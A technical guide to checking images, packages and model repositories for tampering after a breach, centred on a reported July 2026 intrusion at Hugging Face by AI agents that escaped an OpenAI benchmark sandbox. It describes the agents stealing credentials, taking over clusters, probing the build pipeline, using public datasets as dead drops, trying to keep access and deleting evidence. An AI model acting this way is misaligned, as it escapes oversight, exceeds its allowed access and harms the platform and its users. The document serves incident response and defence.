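# Verifying machine-learning artifacts after an intrusion: container images, published packages and model repositories

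## What has to be checked after an intrusion, and with what

Machine-learning platforms distribute trained models, datasets, code libraries and packaged server applications for other people to download and use. After an intrusion, the operator has to check whether the intruder changed any of these files, because a changed file can compromise the systems of everyone who uses it. Security engineers call this integrity verification. Most of its methods come from ordinary software distribution, where the problem is older.

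Checking whether an intruder changed any artifacts is a separate job from finding out what the intruder read or stole. In 2022 npm, the main registry for JavaScript code (a registry is a service that stores and serves packages or container images), had to do both. An attacker used access tokens stolen from two outside services to copy npm's private code repositories, found a cloud access key in the files, and used it to reach the storage that held the packages. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) lists what the attacker took, including old login details for about 100,000 users. Because the attacker could also reach the packages, GitHub, which owns npm, went through its logs and ran a hash check on every version of every package. It said it was "currently confident" that the attacker had not modified any published package or released a new version of one.

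In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a large public host of models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026). This intrusion is the main case discussed below. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports on both the company's own software and its users' files.

### The artifacts, who writes them and who runs them

Here, an artifact is anything a platform distributes. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user, defines the word more broadly as an immutable blob of data. Because a given set of bytes never changes, an intruder instead changes which bytes a user receives when requesting a name. Some names are tags, readable labels such as "latest" or "v1.2". The owner can legitimately move a tag from one set of bytes to another, so a moved tag alone does not prove tampering.

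| Artifact | What it holds | Who writes it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container image | A program plus the operating-system files it needs, stored in layers | Usually an automated build system, which pushes it to a registry such as Docker Hub | Servers, often including the platform's own |
| Package | A code library | Its maintainers or their build system, which upload it to a registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm | Anyone who installs it, or installs something that depends on it |
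| Model or dataset repository | Weights, configuration, tokenizer files, data, sometimes code | The account that owns the repository | Users who load the files on their own machines |
| Space (a hosted application on Hugging Face) | The application's source files | The account that owns the repository | The platform, in a container; visitors reach it through a browser |

The column of writers matters most after an intrusion. A company that publishes its own images and packages has the source code and build records, so it can work out what each should contain. For a user's model, the company only received an upload. It may have a record of what arrived, but only the user can confirm whether that is what they meant to publish.

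*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, separates model producers, consumers and distributors, but notes that anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model and republishes it is both a consumer and a producer. A tampered model can therefore turn up inside derived models whose developers did nothing wrong.

Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can execute code when a program loads them, so a swapped model file can do everything a swapped program can. A file that contains only numbers can also be harmful. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites earlier work on backdoored neural networks, which behave normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. A user who tries such a model on ordinary inputs would probably notice nothing wrong.

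### Digests, signatures, attestations, provenance and logs

Nearly every check starts from a digest, the short fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. A common choice, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people write as 64 hexadecimal characters. Take a file that holds only the five letters "hello", with no line break, and change its first byte so that the small h becomes a capital:

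| File contents | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| hello | `2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824` |
| Hello | `185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969` |

The two files differ by one bit, and their digests look unrelated. Comparing digests is useful because the hash function is collision resistant, meaning it is hard to find two inputs with the same output. To alter a model and keep its digest, an intruder would need such a pair in which one input is the original model.

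Hashing a package is quick, but hashing a model can take much longer. The usual method processes a file block by block, and each step has to wait for the one before. For GPT2-XL, a model of about 1.6 billion parameters and small by present standards, Gan and Ghodsi report hashing times of up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. That is tolerable for one download but a burden for a hub that wants to re-read everything it stores. A Merkle tree lets computers hash the blocks in parallel. It hashes each block separately, then hashes the results together in pairs, level by level, until one root digest remains. A change to any block changes the root.

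A digest identifies a file's bytes but doesn't show who published them, so a signature is needed for that. A publisher keeps a private key secret and gives out the matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the file's digest, and anyone who has the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. If a publisher signs the "hello" file and somebody later swaps in "Hello", the user's software hashes the file it received, gets the digest that starts 185f, and the verification fails. A model consists of many files, so the signer lists them with their digests in a manifest and signs the manifest. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this.

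A bare signature, though, does not record what the signer meant by it. One signature might mean "we built this" and another "we tested this", so the signer and the verifier have to agree on the meaning beforehand. SLSA's *Software attestations* presents the attestation as the general remedy. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies an artifact by its digest (the subject) and makes a claim about it (the predicate), and the signature only establishes who made the statement.

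Willison's *PyPI now supports digital attestations* shows the attestation for a test release of his command-line tool llm. Its subject is the file `llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl`, with a SHA-256 digest beginning dde98995. The predicate type marks it as a claim about publishing. The publisher is the workflow `publish.yml` in the repository simonw/llm, and the attestation includes its entry number in a public log, 148798240.

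The entry with that number also identifies the exact version of the source code that went into the build. This is provenance, the record of an artifact's source, builder and inputs. CoSAI gives templates for integrity and provenance claims. An integrity claim has the form "model X has this digest, according to identity A", and a provenance claim has the form "process P made model X from inputs I, according to identity A". In principle, a user can compare provenance with what they expected, for example that llm was built from simonw/llm and not from a stranger's copy. How much anyone should trust a provenance record depends on how well the build system protects it, which SLSA grades in levels.

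The last tool is the transparency log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains it using the programming language Go. When a developer first adds a Go library to a project, the Go tool computes the library's digest and writes it to a file called `go.sum`, and later downloads have to match it. That protects every download except the first. To cover the first, Go uses a central database of correct digests. An insider or intruder could edit an ordinary database, so Go's is a log that only accepts additions. The log uses a Merkle tree, so altering an old entry would change the root, and independent parties monitoring the log would notice.

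Rekor, the public log run by the open-source signing project Sigstore, works on the same principle for signatures. In its *Rekor* documentation, Sigstore invites outside auditors to confirm that nobody has changed or removed entries. A log does not vet its entries, so an attacker with a stolen identity can sign a malicious release and the log will record it like any other. The attacker cannot then hide the entry, but this helps only if the real owner of the identity is checking the log. Trail of Bits says that a log loses much of its value if nobody monitors it.

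### Unchanged, genuine, safe

These tools answer different questions, and it is easy to hear an answer to one as an answer to another. *Is the file unchanged?* *Did it come from the stated publisher?* *Is it safe to run?*

An integrity check can show only that an artifact has not changed since a particular moment. A digest taken when a model reached the hub will not reveal changes made between the end of training and the upload. CoSAI describes this case, with a malicious or compromised insider altering the model, and therefore recommends signing as early as possible.

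A valid signature does not prove that an artifact came from its publisher. Sigstore lets people sign with an existing account or build workflow instead of a long-lived key. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature of this kind guarantees that the signer successfully logged in under that identity at that time, but not that the signer had any right to the account.

Neither answer shows that an artifact is safe. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns against reading an attestation as proof that a package is trustworthy. In its example, the attestation for `sampleproject-4.0.0.tar.gz` shows that the file came unmodified from the GitHub repository pypa/sampleproject, but users must decide for themselves whether to trust that repository. The same limit applies to machine-learning packages such as ONNX, a library for exchanging models between frameworks. Verifying an ONNX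 release shows that "the artifact has not been modified", in the project's words, that the project's own build system produced it, and that the signature is in a public log. It does not show whether the code has a flaw or a backdoor. The extreme case is SpySheriff, malware sold as anti-spyware, which SLSA lists among its real-world examples. An unmodified copy from the publisher would have passed on the first two questions and still infected the machine.

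The attack on LiteLLM shows that a file can be unchanged since publication and still come from an attacker. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs one interface to many language models. On March 24, 2026, somebody published version 1.82.8 to PyPI with code that stole passwords and keys. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the account by the company that first reported the attack, found no matching tag or release in the project's GitHub repository and inferred that the attacker had uploaded the package directly. Nothing suggests that PyPI's storage altered the file after upload, so a check for changes since publication would have passed.

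Attestations might have helped here. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that if LiteLLM had used attestations and trusted publishing (uploading with a short-lived token tied to a named build workflow instead of a stored password or key), some users would have noticed something odd. These users keep a lock file, a project's saved list of exact dependencies, in the format that records attestation data. The argument is plausible if the attacker's upload skips the build workflow, but much weaker if the attacker gets inside it.

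### What every check needs

The question of whether a file is unchanged is the one an operator has to answer first, and any check of it needs:

- the artifact as the platform serves it now;
- a trusted reference, meaning a record of what the artifact should be, held where the intruder could not alter it;
- a machine to do the comparison that the intruder did not control.

A 2021 incident at Codecov, a service that measures how much of a program its tests cover, involved all of these. An attacker used leaked credentials to replace a script in the cloud storage from which customers downloaded it. On April 1 a customer hashed the script they had received and found that the result did not match the SHA-256 digest on GitHub. Codecov says this is how it first learned of the attack. The discovery depended on the customer having the script as served, a reference in a different system from the storage,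 and their own computer. If the customer had instead hashed a clean copy from the source repository, it would have matched, and the bad script would have kept reaching everyone else.

The checking machine is the easiest of these to forget. An intruder who controls it can make the comparison program report a match whatever the bytes are. Gan and Ghodsi include a compromised hub in their threat model but assume that the users who verify are secure, and every scheme of this sort seems to need some version of that assumption. A milder form of the mistake is to look up the digest that the storage system recorded at upload without re-reading the file. If the intruder replaced the file's bytes but left that record alone, the recorded digest still matches the expected one.

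Most of the difficulty is in protecting the reference digest, because people naturally keep it next to the file. In the five-letter example, a server holds the "hello" file and a text file with its digest, which starts 2cf2. An intruder who can write to the server replaces "hello" with "Hello", runs SHA-256 on it, and overwrites the text file with the new digest, which starts 185f. Every user who then checks the file gets a match. The comparison still catches a damaged download, but a match doesn't rule out tampering by an intruder who could write to both files.

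LiteLLM 1.82.8 contained malware but would have passed a check against RECORD, the manifest included in a Python package. StepSecurity, a security vendor, found the malicious file `litellm_init.pth` properly listed there with its SHA-256 digest and its size of 34,628 bytes. Whoever assembled the package had produced a manifest that covered the malware, so the check would have shown only that the files matched that manifest.

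Unlike a digest, a signature can safely be stored beside the file, because an intruder can't make a new one without the private key. For this to protect users from a compromised distributor, the producer has to sign before the upload and keep the key somewhere the intruder never reached. The user has to know from another source which key or identity to expect, verify the signature, and treat a missing one as a warning, because an intruder who can't forge a signature can often delete it. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model is too strong without these conditions. Similarly, according to PyPI's documentation, software can automatically detect when a new release has no attestation but earlier ones had one from a known identity.

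If an artifact was never signed, the best reference may be an old digest stored where the intruder could not reach it. GitHub's 2022 notice does not explain what it compared npm's package hashes against, so a reader cannot tell whether the attacker could have reached those records too. But npm's lock files also store digests, and many projects have copies that an intruder in npm's storage could not change. `go.sum` files can serve the same purpose. They trust the first download, which is a weakness in everyday use, but if that download happened before the exposure window (the period in which the intruder could have changed or published artifacts), the recorded digest predates any tampering. An artifact that first appeared during the window has no such older record, so the operator has to check it with whoever made it or against the source.

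## Working out what the intruder could have changed: Hugging Face, July 2026

An operator cannot choose a trusted reference until it knows which systems the intruder could write to, and when. It also has to get the intruder out, because a comparison made on Monday is no use for a file that somebody changes on Tuesday. So several steps come before anyone compares a digest, roughly in this order:

1. Pause releases, so that a build system the intruder may control does not send out new images or packages.
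2. Copy the logs to a place the intruder cannot reach.
3. Revoke the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the intruder may hold.
4. Rebuild the compromised machines from clean sources.
5. List every credential the intruder touched, with everything each one could write to.
6. Fix the exposure window.
7. Choose a trusted reference for each kind of artifact.

The operator needs to copy the logs before rebuilding, because a rebuild wipes the disks that hold them. Copying can delay the revocation of stolen keys, which keep working in the meantime. An operator that already sends its logs to a separate system can revoke keys without waiting for a copy, but it should first save a record of what each credential allowed. After a key is deleted or an overly broad permission is corrected, the live configuration no longer shows what the intruder could have done with it.

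In its disclosure of July 16, Hugging Face said it had fixed the flaws the intruder used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It said it had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution. It did not mention pausing releases.

### Four and a half days in July

The intruders were AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models find and exploit software flaws, and Hugging Face believes they were after the benchmark's solutions. They escaped OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, then took over an unsecured sandbox that a third party had left open to the internet. From there they sent Hugging Face malicious datasets, whose configuration made the company's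 dataset-processing workers disclose local files and later run the agents' code.

When Hugging Face first checked what the intruder could have changed, it did not know who the intruder was or what it wanted, which is usual after an intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after the July 16 disclosure. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked to have credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

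The detailed account is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that the company published on July 27. It covers about 17,600 recovered actions, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* has the exact total, 17,613. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by a technology company, breaks it down by day:

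| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment, setting up channels for commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Taking over machines and clusters, probing the software supply chain, joining the internal network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network, reaching source control |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

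The most important events took place on the evening of July 11. By 19:53 UTC the agents had full control of one machine in a production cluster, and they spread from it to eleven machines. At 21:23 they connected a compromised machine to the company's private network. At 22:43 they used a stolen credential that gave them administrator rights over several clusters.

The agents' aim was narrow, and some of their behavior was cautious. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, pointed out that the agents made every destructive call to the cloud provider with a setting that only simulates the action. This makes sabotage less likely, but it can't replace checking the artifacts. An intruder with no interest in harming users might still alter an image or a package to reach something it does want.

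### Recovering what the intruder did

Much of the timeline's detail comes from the agents' logs. According to the text quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs from the outside sandbox while stopping the intrusion. Its staff then matched the recorded actions against the company's logs from the dataset workers and other systems. The two sets of logs together are better evidence than either alone, because an action missing from one may appear in the other.

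The record includes only what investigators could recover. An intruder with full control of a machine can edit its logs, so from the evening of July 11, the local logs on the eleven machines could be trusted only as far as copies already sent elsewhere could confirm them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits.

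Even complete logs can be unreadable. The agents cut their messages into pieces, compressed them and scrambled them with a key. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually identified, and Hugging Face recovered the rest after reproducing the key. It decoded the material with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself, after Anthropic's models had refused much of the work. The true share found by the plain search may be lower than 25%, because investigators may not have identified every stolen secret.

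It seems safer to revoke every secret that was readable from a machine the intruder controlled, even if no log shows that anyone copied it.

### What each credential could write to

A list of stolen credentials becomes useful when each entry shows what its holder could change. The list also has to include indirect access. The operator starts with the credentials on the first compromised machine and adds every system those credentials can write to. The operator then adds every secret readable from those systems and every system those secrets can write to, and repeats this step until it adds nothing new.

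The table below lists the main links in the long chain at Hugging Face. It follows noze's description, except for the entry on the secret with 136 keys, which comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The last column is inferred from what each credential could reach and is not Hugging Face's own list.

| What the agents obtained | What it let them do | What an operator would have to check |
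|---|---|---|
| Secrets and tokens from a dataset worker | Whatever each token allowed | Every system that accepts one of the tokens |
| The key that signs internal login tokens | Make valid, short-lived tokens of their own | Every service that accepts such tokens, up to the moment someone replaces the key |
| The credential of a shared connector | Administer several clusters | Everything running in those clusters, and any storage they can write to |
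| A GitHub App (a program with its own permissions on GitHub) | Write to repositories and open pull requests | Commits, branches, build workflows, and whatever the build system made from them |
| A private-network key tagged for build automation | Reach 181 devices on the internal network | Build machines, and any log or backup server on that network |
| One secret object holding 136 keys | Whatever each key allowed | Each of the 136 keys separately |

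An operator should check a credential's permissions in the live system rather than infer them from its name or documentation. For example, someone had mistakenly bound the connector's account to the group with unrestricted control of Kubernetes, the software that runs the company's containers. Anyone who judged that credential by its intended job would have put it far down the list.

The key that signs login tokens causes a different problem. Revoking the tokens an intruder stole does nothing about the tokens it can make, so the operator has to replace the key itself. (A stolen key for signing artifacts is worse still, because users outside the company rely on it.)

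Hugging Face's controls also refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. Refusals help narrow down what the intruder reached, but each one shows only that one attempt with one credential failed. Despite these refusals, the agents got the object with 136 keys.

For images and packages, the GitHub App is the most worrying entry. It gave the agents write access to source code in what *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes as a small set of repositories. If someone with that access commits a change, the company's own build system can turn the altered source into an image and publish it to the registry from the usual account. The image would then pass every later check as an official release.

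The agents also opened a pull request to probe the build pipeline. A pull request proposes a change for a repository's maintainers to accept. Many projects automatically test each proposal on their build system, so the proposed code can run on a build machine before anyone has read it. If the pipeline is badly configured, that code can read the publishing keys and release a package while leaving the main source unchanged. A review of the source would not reveal this, so the operator has to check the published packages as well.

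### The exposure window

July 11 looks like a natural start to the window for Hugging Face. The agents entered production that day, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and noze's breakdown lists the first supply-chain activity on the same date.

A cautious operator would start from the first recovered action, at 02:28 UTC on July 9, rather than from July 11. The first flaw in dataset processing exposed secrets without the agents running any code inside the company, and a token taken that way can be used from outside. Hugging Face's replay page also dates "initial access" to July 9, though the phrase may refer to the outside sandbox.

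New evidence can move the start date even earlier. The Swarm traces investigators, who worked from public links the agents had left behind, date the agents' first access to outside websites to July 8. This shows how a start date taken from recovered logs can be too late, and why it is worth adding a margin, though it doesn't show that the agents touched Hugging Face a day sooner.

The end of the window is easier to get wrong. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on July 13, and the last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC. But a stolen credential works from anywhere until somebody revokes it, so the window stays open until the last revocation. The July 16 disclosure doesn't say when the credentials were revoked, and by then Hugging Face had only begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

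People other than the original intruder could also have used the keys, because the agents had posted Hugging Face API keys and other sensitive data in links that anyone could open. Swarm traces found those links still public more than two months later. Hugging Face told the investigators that it had revoked all the access keys in July and already had copies of the payloads, though it had not known about that list of links. Nothing suggests that a stranger used a key in the meantime. Still, an operator should treat the window as the period in which anyone holding a stolen credential could have written something.

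Hugging Face corrected its timeline to distinguish the whole recovered campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the activity inside its own infrastructure, which lasted about two and a half. Someone who used the shorter figure as the window to check would have skipped about two days of uploads. But each day added to the window also brings in legitimate files with no earlier record, because users keep publishing on a busy hub.

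### What Hugging Face checked and found

Hugging Face's main findings, as reported by noze, were:

- no unauthorized commits, branches or changes to build workflows in source control;
- published container images and packages that matched their expected digests;
- an internal database, part of the dataset server, that the agents had read but not written to;
- five customer datasets that the agents had opened, and no other customer models, datasets, Spaces or packages affected.

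These findings rest on different kinds of evidence. A matching digest shows directly that the file is unchanged, if the reference digest is good. The database finding seems to rest on the records showing no writes, so it depends on how complete those records are. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the narrower claim that no database write came from the nodes that Hugging Face examined.

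The finding of "no unauthorized commits, branches" in source control also needs qualifying, because the agents opened a pull request, which normally proposes commits from a branch or copy of a repository. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports instead that no unauthorized change shipped through the software supply chain. Most likely, nobody merged the pull request. That would be reassuring about the main source code, but it leaves open what ran when the build system picked up the pull request.

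For images and packages, the match with the expected digests is strong evidence that they weren't altered if Hugging Face kept those digests in a registry or archive that none of the stolen credentials could write to. Neither the July 16 disclosure nor noze's summary of the timeline gives their location. An intruder could have changed an image and its expected digest together if the digests were in one of the clusters that the agents administered. No sign of this has emerged, but the match alone doesn't rule it out.

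The same question applies to the machine that made the comparison. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised nodes, so the obvious danger is gone if the comparison ran after the rebuild. It is also absent if the comparison ran on a machine that the agents never reached.

Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, and OpenAI said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models did on its own and Hugging Face's networks. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no public results from the OpenAI side as of August 16.

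The published account also changed after July 27. The early wording, which skybrian copied in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, described the five datasets as holding ExploitGym and CyberGym "challenge solutions". The corrected text, in Schneier on Security's extract, states only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to those challenges and solutions. Hugging Face had evidently not established that every file was an answer key.

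Other corrections concerned third parties. On July 29, by Forlini's account, Hugging Face "quietly" changed the timeline to clarify that Modal, the cloud company whose customer had left the sandbox open, had not itself been compromised. An edit dated July 30 clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's deployment, and that an unknown third party had set up the outside sandbox and labeled it CyberGym. These edits don't alter the findings about images and packages, but anyone citing the timeline should record which version they read. The blog post links to its source file in a public GitHub repository, where readers can in principle look up the edits.

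### Files that the agents added

All the comparisons so far start from an artifact that existed before the intrusion, but the agents also created new ones. They used public datasets on Hugging Face as dead drops, where one party leaves material for another to collect, and hid compressed data in commits and branches. They put the output of commands they ran inside the company into these datasets and read it back from the outside sandbox.

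A check that works through a list of known files will miss this. Suppose a repository held one file before the intrusion and holds two now:

| File | Digest in the trusted reference | Digest of the file now |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 2cf2… | 2cf2… |
| `notes.bin` | none | 185f… |

A program that takes each entry in the reference and looks for the matching file will detect deleted files but not added ones. Here it makes one comparison, gets one match and reports no problem. To find `notes.bin`, it also has to look up each current file in the reference. This second check doesn't detect deleted files, so the program needs both.

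On a platform that keeps version histories, the comparison also has to cover more than the files a visitor sees. If an intruder puts material on a new branch, the default branch does not change, and a user who downloads the dataset in the usual way gets the same bytes as before.

Nearly every addition to a public hub is legitimate, so the operator has to narrow the search. It can look at accounts that the intruder created, uploads made with stolen tokens, and repositories that appear in the recovered logs. Outsiders can also help. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories that the agents had used as dead drops, which the security company found through its own monitoring. The company catalogued 547 objects in the repositories' contents and histories and retrieved 510. These included the source code of the agents' tools, output from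 commands, and stolen files that were largely intact.

Because of those stolen files, the operator should look for added files even if no user would ever run them. A public repository that contains a company's secrets is a leak, and any credentials in it should be revoked. The operator should copy the files before deleting them, since they are evidence of what the intruder took.

Some additions will be on other companies' systems. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, one of them to store data, and Swarm traces reports that the agents uploaded vulnerable images to Docker Hub. Hugging Face could not have found these by checking its own platform. The agents also relayed traffic through a Space that worked as an open proxy. Comparing digests can't detect this, because using an application does not alter its files.

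### Choosing the trusted references

With the credential list and the exposure window settled, an operator can test each possible reference. It should predate the window, none of the stolen credentials should have been able to write to it, and it should identify the exact bytes of the artifact. Each of the usual candidates has a characteristic weakness:

| Reference | Why an intruder would struggle to alter it | Where it falls short |
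|---|---|---|
| Offline backup | Nothing on the network can write to it | It misses whatever the platform published after the last backup |
| Mirror | Another organization runs it, with other credentials | It may copy an altered file automatically |
| Build log | It records the digest when the build finishes | It often sits in or near the build system |
| Users' copies | They are spread over many unrelated machines | The operator has to find them and establish their dates |
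| Transparency log | Outsiders can detect a changed or missing entry | It covers only what somebody signed, and will accept a stolen identity |

An offline backup is the most useful of these when it is recent enough, because it holds the files themselves and lets the operator restore an altered artifact as well as detect it. But its value depends heavily on dating the start of the intrusion window correctly. If the intruder arrived a week earlier than estimated, the backup may already contain the change, in which case the altered artifact will match it.

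Mirror operators try to keep their copies current, so an altered file may reach a mirror within hours. A mirror is a good reference if it keeps old versions, or if someone stops it from synchronizing as soon as the intrusion is discovered, which is a good reason to contact mirror operators on the first day.

Build logs tie an artifact to its source, which backups do not. After the Hugging Face intrusion, only logs that had already been sent to a separate system could have been trusted, because the agents had probed the build pipeline and held a network key tagged for build automation. Some distributors have no build logs. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Debian, a Linux distribution that builds its packages from source on its own machines, with programming-language registries, which accept files that authors have built anywhere.

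A registry's own signature shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded, so it exposes a tampered mirror. But Nesbitt notes that a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one, and the malicious LiteLLM release reached users without anyone altering a stored file. The signature is therefore useful for checking artifacts uploaded before the intrusion window, but it adds very little for those uploaded during it.

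In a hypothetical case, a company releases one package on July 1 and another on July 12, and the intrusion window opens on July 9. For the first package, the company might have a backup from July 6, the digest that the registry recorded at upload, and lock files that customers saved in the first week of July. If these all agree with the file the registry now serves, an intruder who changed that file would also have had to alter several unrelated systems. For the second package, all such records date from inside the window, so they could agree with each other and still describe the intruder's file.

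Users' copies are in some ways the best reference, because no intruder can reach them all, and a customer's copy exposed the attack on Codecov. But a lack of reports from users after an intrusion is weak evidence that nothing changed, because most users' software would probably install an altered package without warning. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install packages, would detect a compromised repository adding malicious code to legitimate packages. Fewer than half used lock files that checked for tampering by default, and only two verified every package they downloaded. To use users' copies, an operator has to publish the digests of what it is serving now and ask people who downloaded the same versions before the window to compare them.

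## Checking container images

Container images are easier to check than most artifacts because their format includes a digest for every part. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reported that its published images matched their expected digests. A match verifies more or less of an image depending on which digest was compared.

### How one digest covers a whole image

Most images follow a standard from the Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry body. Suppose a company publishes a model server as `server:2.4`. Its files are in layers, which are archives that the container software stacks in order. The operating system might come first, then Python and its libraries, then the company's own code. The security company Quarkslab explains that a separate configuration file sets the properties of the running program, such as the command that starts it. Under OCI's specification, the image's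 manifest lists the digests of exactly one configuration file and possibly many layers.

Different processors need different program files, so publishers often build an image several times. An index then lists one manifest for each processor type, again by digest.

If an intruder changes one byte in the code layer, every digest above it changes too. In this example the first row reuses the digests of "hello" and "Hello", and the others are invented:

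| Part of `server:2.4` | Digest before | Digest after |
|---|---|---|
| Code layer | 2cf2… | 185f… |
| Manifest, which contains the layer's digest | 7a31… | c904… |
| Index, which contains the manifest's digest | 51d8… | 0be6… |

Someone who requests the image by the digest 51d8… therefore gets either the original or an error, as long as their software checks each part as it arrives.

A tag does not protect against substitution. Anyone who can push to the repository can usually move the tag `2.4` to an altered image, 0be6…, and the next user who requests `server:2.4` gets that image. The old image stays in the registry unchanged but no longer has the tag.

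### Comparing the registry with the build records

The operator first lists every tag in the registry with its digest, then adds the images that have no tag. The standard registry interface lists only tags, so finding untagged images usually requires the registry's own administration tools or direct access to its storage. The operator then compares the full list with the digests that the build system recorded, looking for digests that appear in only one of the two.

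For the example company, with an exposure window of July 9 to 13, the result might look like this:

| Tag | Digest in the build records | Digest in the registry | Pushed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `2.3` | 90ab… | 90ab… | June 2 | Match |
| `2.4` | 51d8… | 0be6… | July 12 | Moved tag |
| none | 51d8… | 51d8… | June 30 | The original 2.4 |
| `2.4.1` | none | 6f3c… | July 11 | No matching build |
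| `2.5` | d417… | d417… | July 10 | Match, but built during the window |

The match for 2.5 is much weaker evidence than the match for 2.3, because the build record for 2.5 also dates from inside the window. The company has to check how that image was built, or rebuild it from source it trusts.

The push times should come from the registry's logs, ideally from copies stored elsewhere. The configuration also contains a creation date, but whoever builds the image can set it to anything.

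The operator compares each suspect image's list of layers with that of the last good build. Layers with the same digest need no further checking. The operator unpacks the others without running them and compares their files with those in the good build. The operator also compares the configuration, because an intruder can change the command that starts the program without changing any layer.

The operator should also check containers that are already running by comparing the digest Kubernetes reports for each one with the list of approved images. Kubernetes may have started one copy of `server:2.4` before the tag moved and another after it, and the deployment file has the same tag for both. Containers that have since stopped will appear only in logs.

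These reports are only as reliable as the machines that supply them. After an intrusion as deep as the one at Hugging Face, it seems safer to rebuild the machines and restart everything from approved digests.

### A moved tag: rebuild or tampering?

In the example, the tag `2.4` should point to 51d8… but now points to 0be6…. Both digests refer to the index, so the image is different. The digests would also differ for an untouched image if the build system had recorded the digest of the manifest for one processor type and the registry returned the digest of the index. The operator can check for this by opening the index and looking for the recorded digest inside it.

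A different image may still be legitimate. Many teams rebuild an old version regularly to pick up security fixes in the operating system, and keep the version number. Even a rebuild from identical source usually produces a new digest, because the build time and the files' timestamps end up in the image. The layers say more:

| Layer | Build of June 30 | What a routine rebuild usually gives | Registry now |
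|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | a40c… | A new digest, matching the supplier's latest release | a40c… |
| Python and libraries | 33e9… | A new digest | 33e9… |
| Company code | 2cf2… | A new digest | 185f… |

The new image has no operating-system fixes, which are the usual reason for a rebuild. The cause could be tampering, but a developer who fixed a bug and republished under the same version number would produce the same pattern, because build tools reuse layers that haven't changed.

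The operator therefore unpacks both code layers. If only timestamps differ, somebody probably ran the build again. An extra `.pth` file in the new layer is far more worrying, because Python can run code from these files whenever it starts. An attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 used this method. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) describes a file called `cook.pth` that launched a password stealer with every Python process.

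Next the operator looks for a build run that produced 0be6…, the source commit it used and the account that pushed the result. To accept the image as a rebuild, the company needs a build record that the intruder couldn't reach, a reviewed commit, and file differences that result from that commit. If a developer remembers pushing a fix by hand, that is a lead, but it can't replace this evidence.

If they are missing, the company should save a copy of the image as evidence, point the tag back to 51d8…, and search its clusters for 0be6…. It should also replace every secret that a container running the suspect image could have read.

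### Signing an image and refusing unsigned ones

Users outside the company cannot see its build records, so they need a signature to verify an image. The two main tools for this, Cosign from Sigstore and Notation from the Notary Project, both sign the image's digest.

With Cosign, the build system pushes the image, obtains its digest, signs a short statement containing that digest, and uploads the signature to the registry. By default, Cosign also records the signature in the Rekor log. Sigstore advises signing a digest rather than a tag, because someone could move the tag between the push and the signing, and the publisher would then sign an image they never built.

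The registry stores an image's signature as a separate object. Older versions of Cosign gave it a tag made from the image's digest, in the form `sha256-<digest>.sig`. Sigstore's *OCI and Referrers* describes the newer method, the default since version 3, in which the signature's manifest refers to the image. The registry can then list everything that refers to a given image. An operator who lists only tags will miss the newer signatures, so the inventory should also include the objects that refer to each image.

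A signature can be missing because an intruder removed it or for a more ordinary reason, such as a signing failure. According to Grafana Labs' *Verify signed container images*, the company signs its Tempo images in a best-effort step after publication. If signing fails, the image remains available but does not pass verification until someone signs it again.

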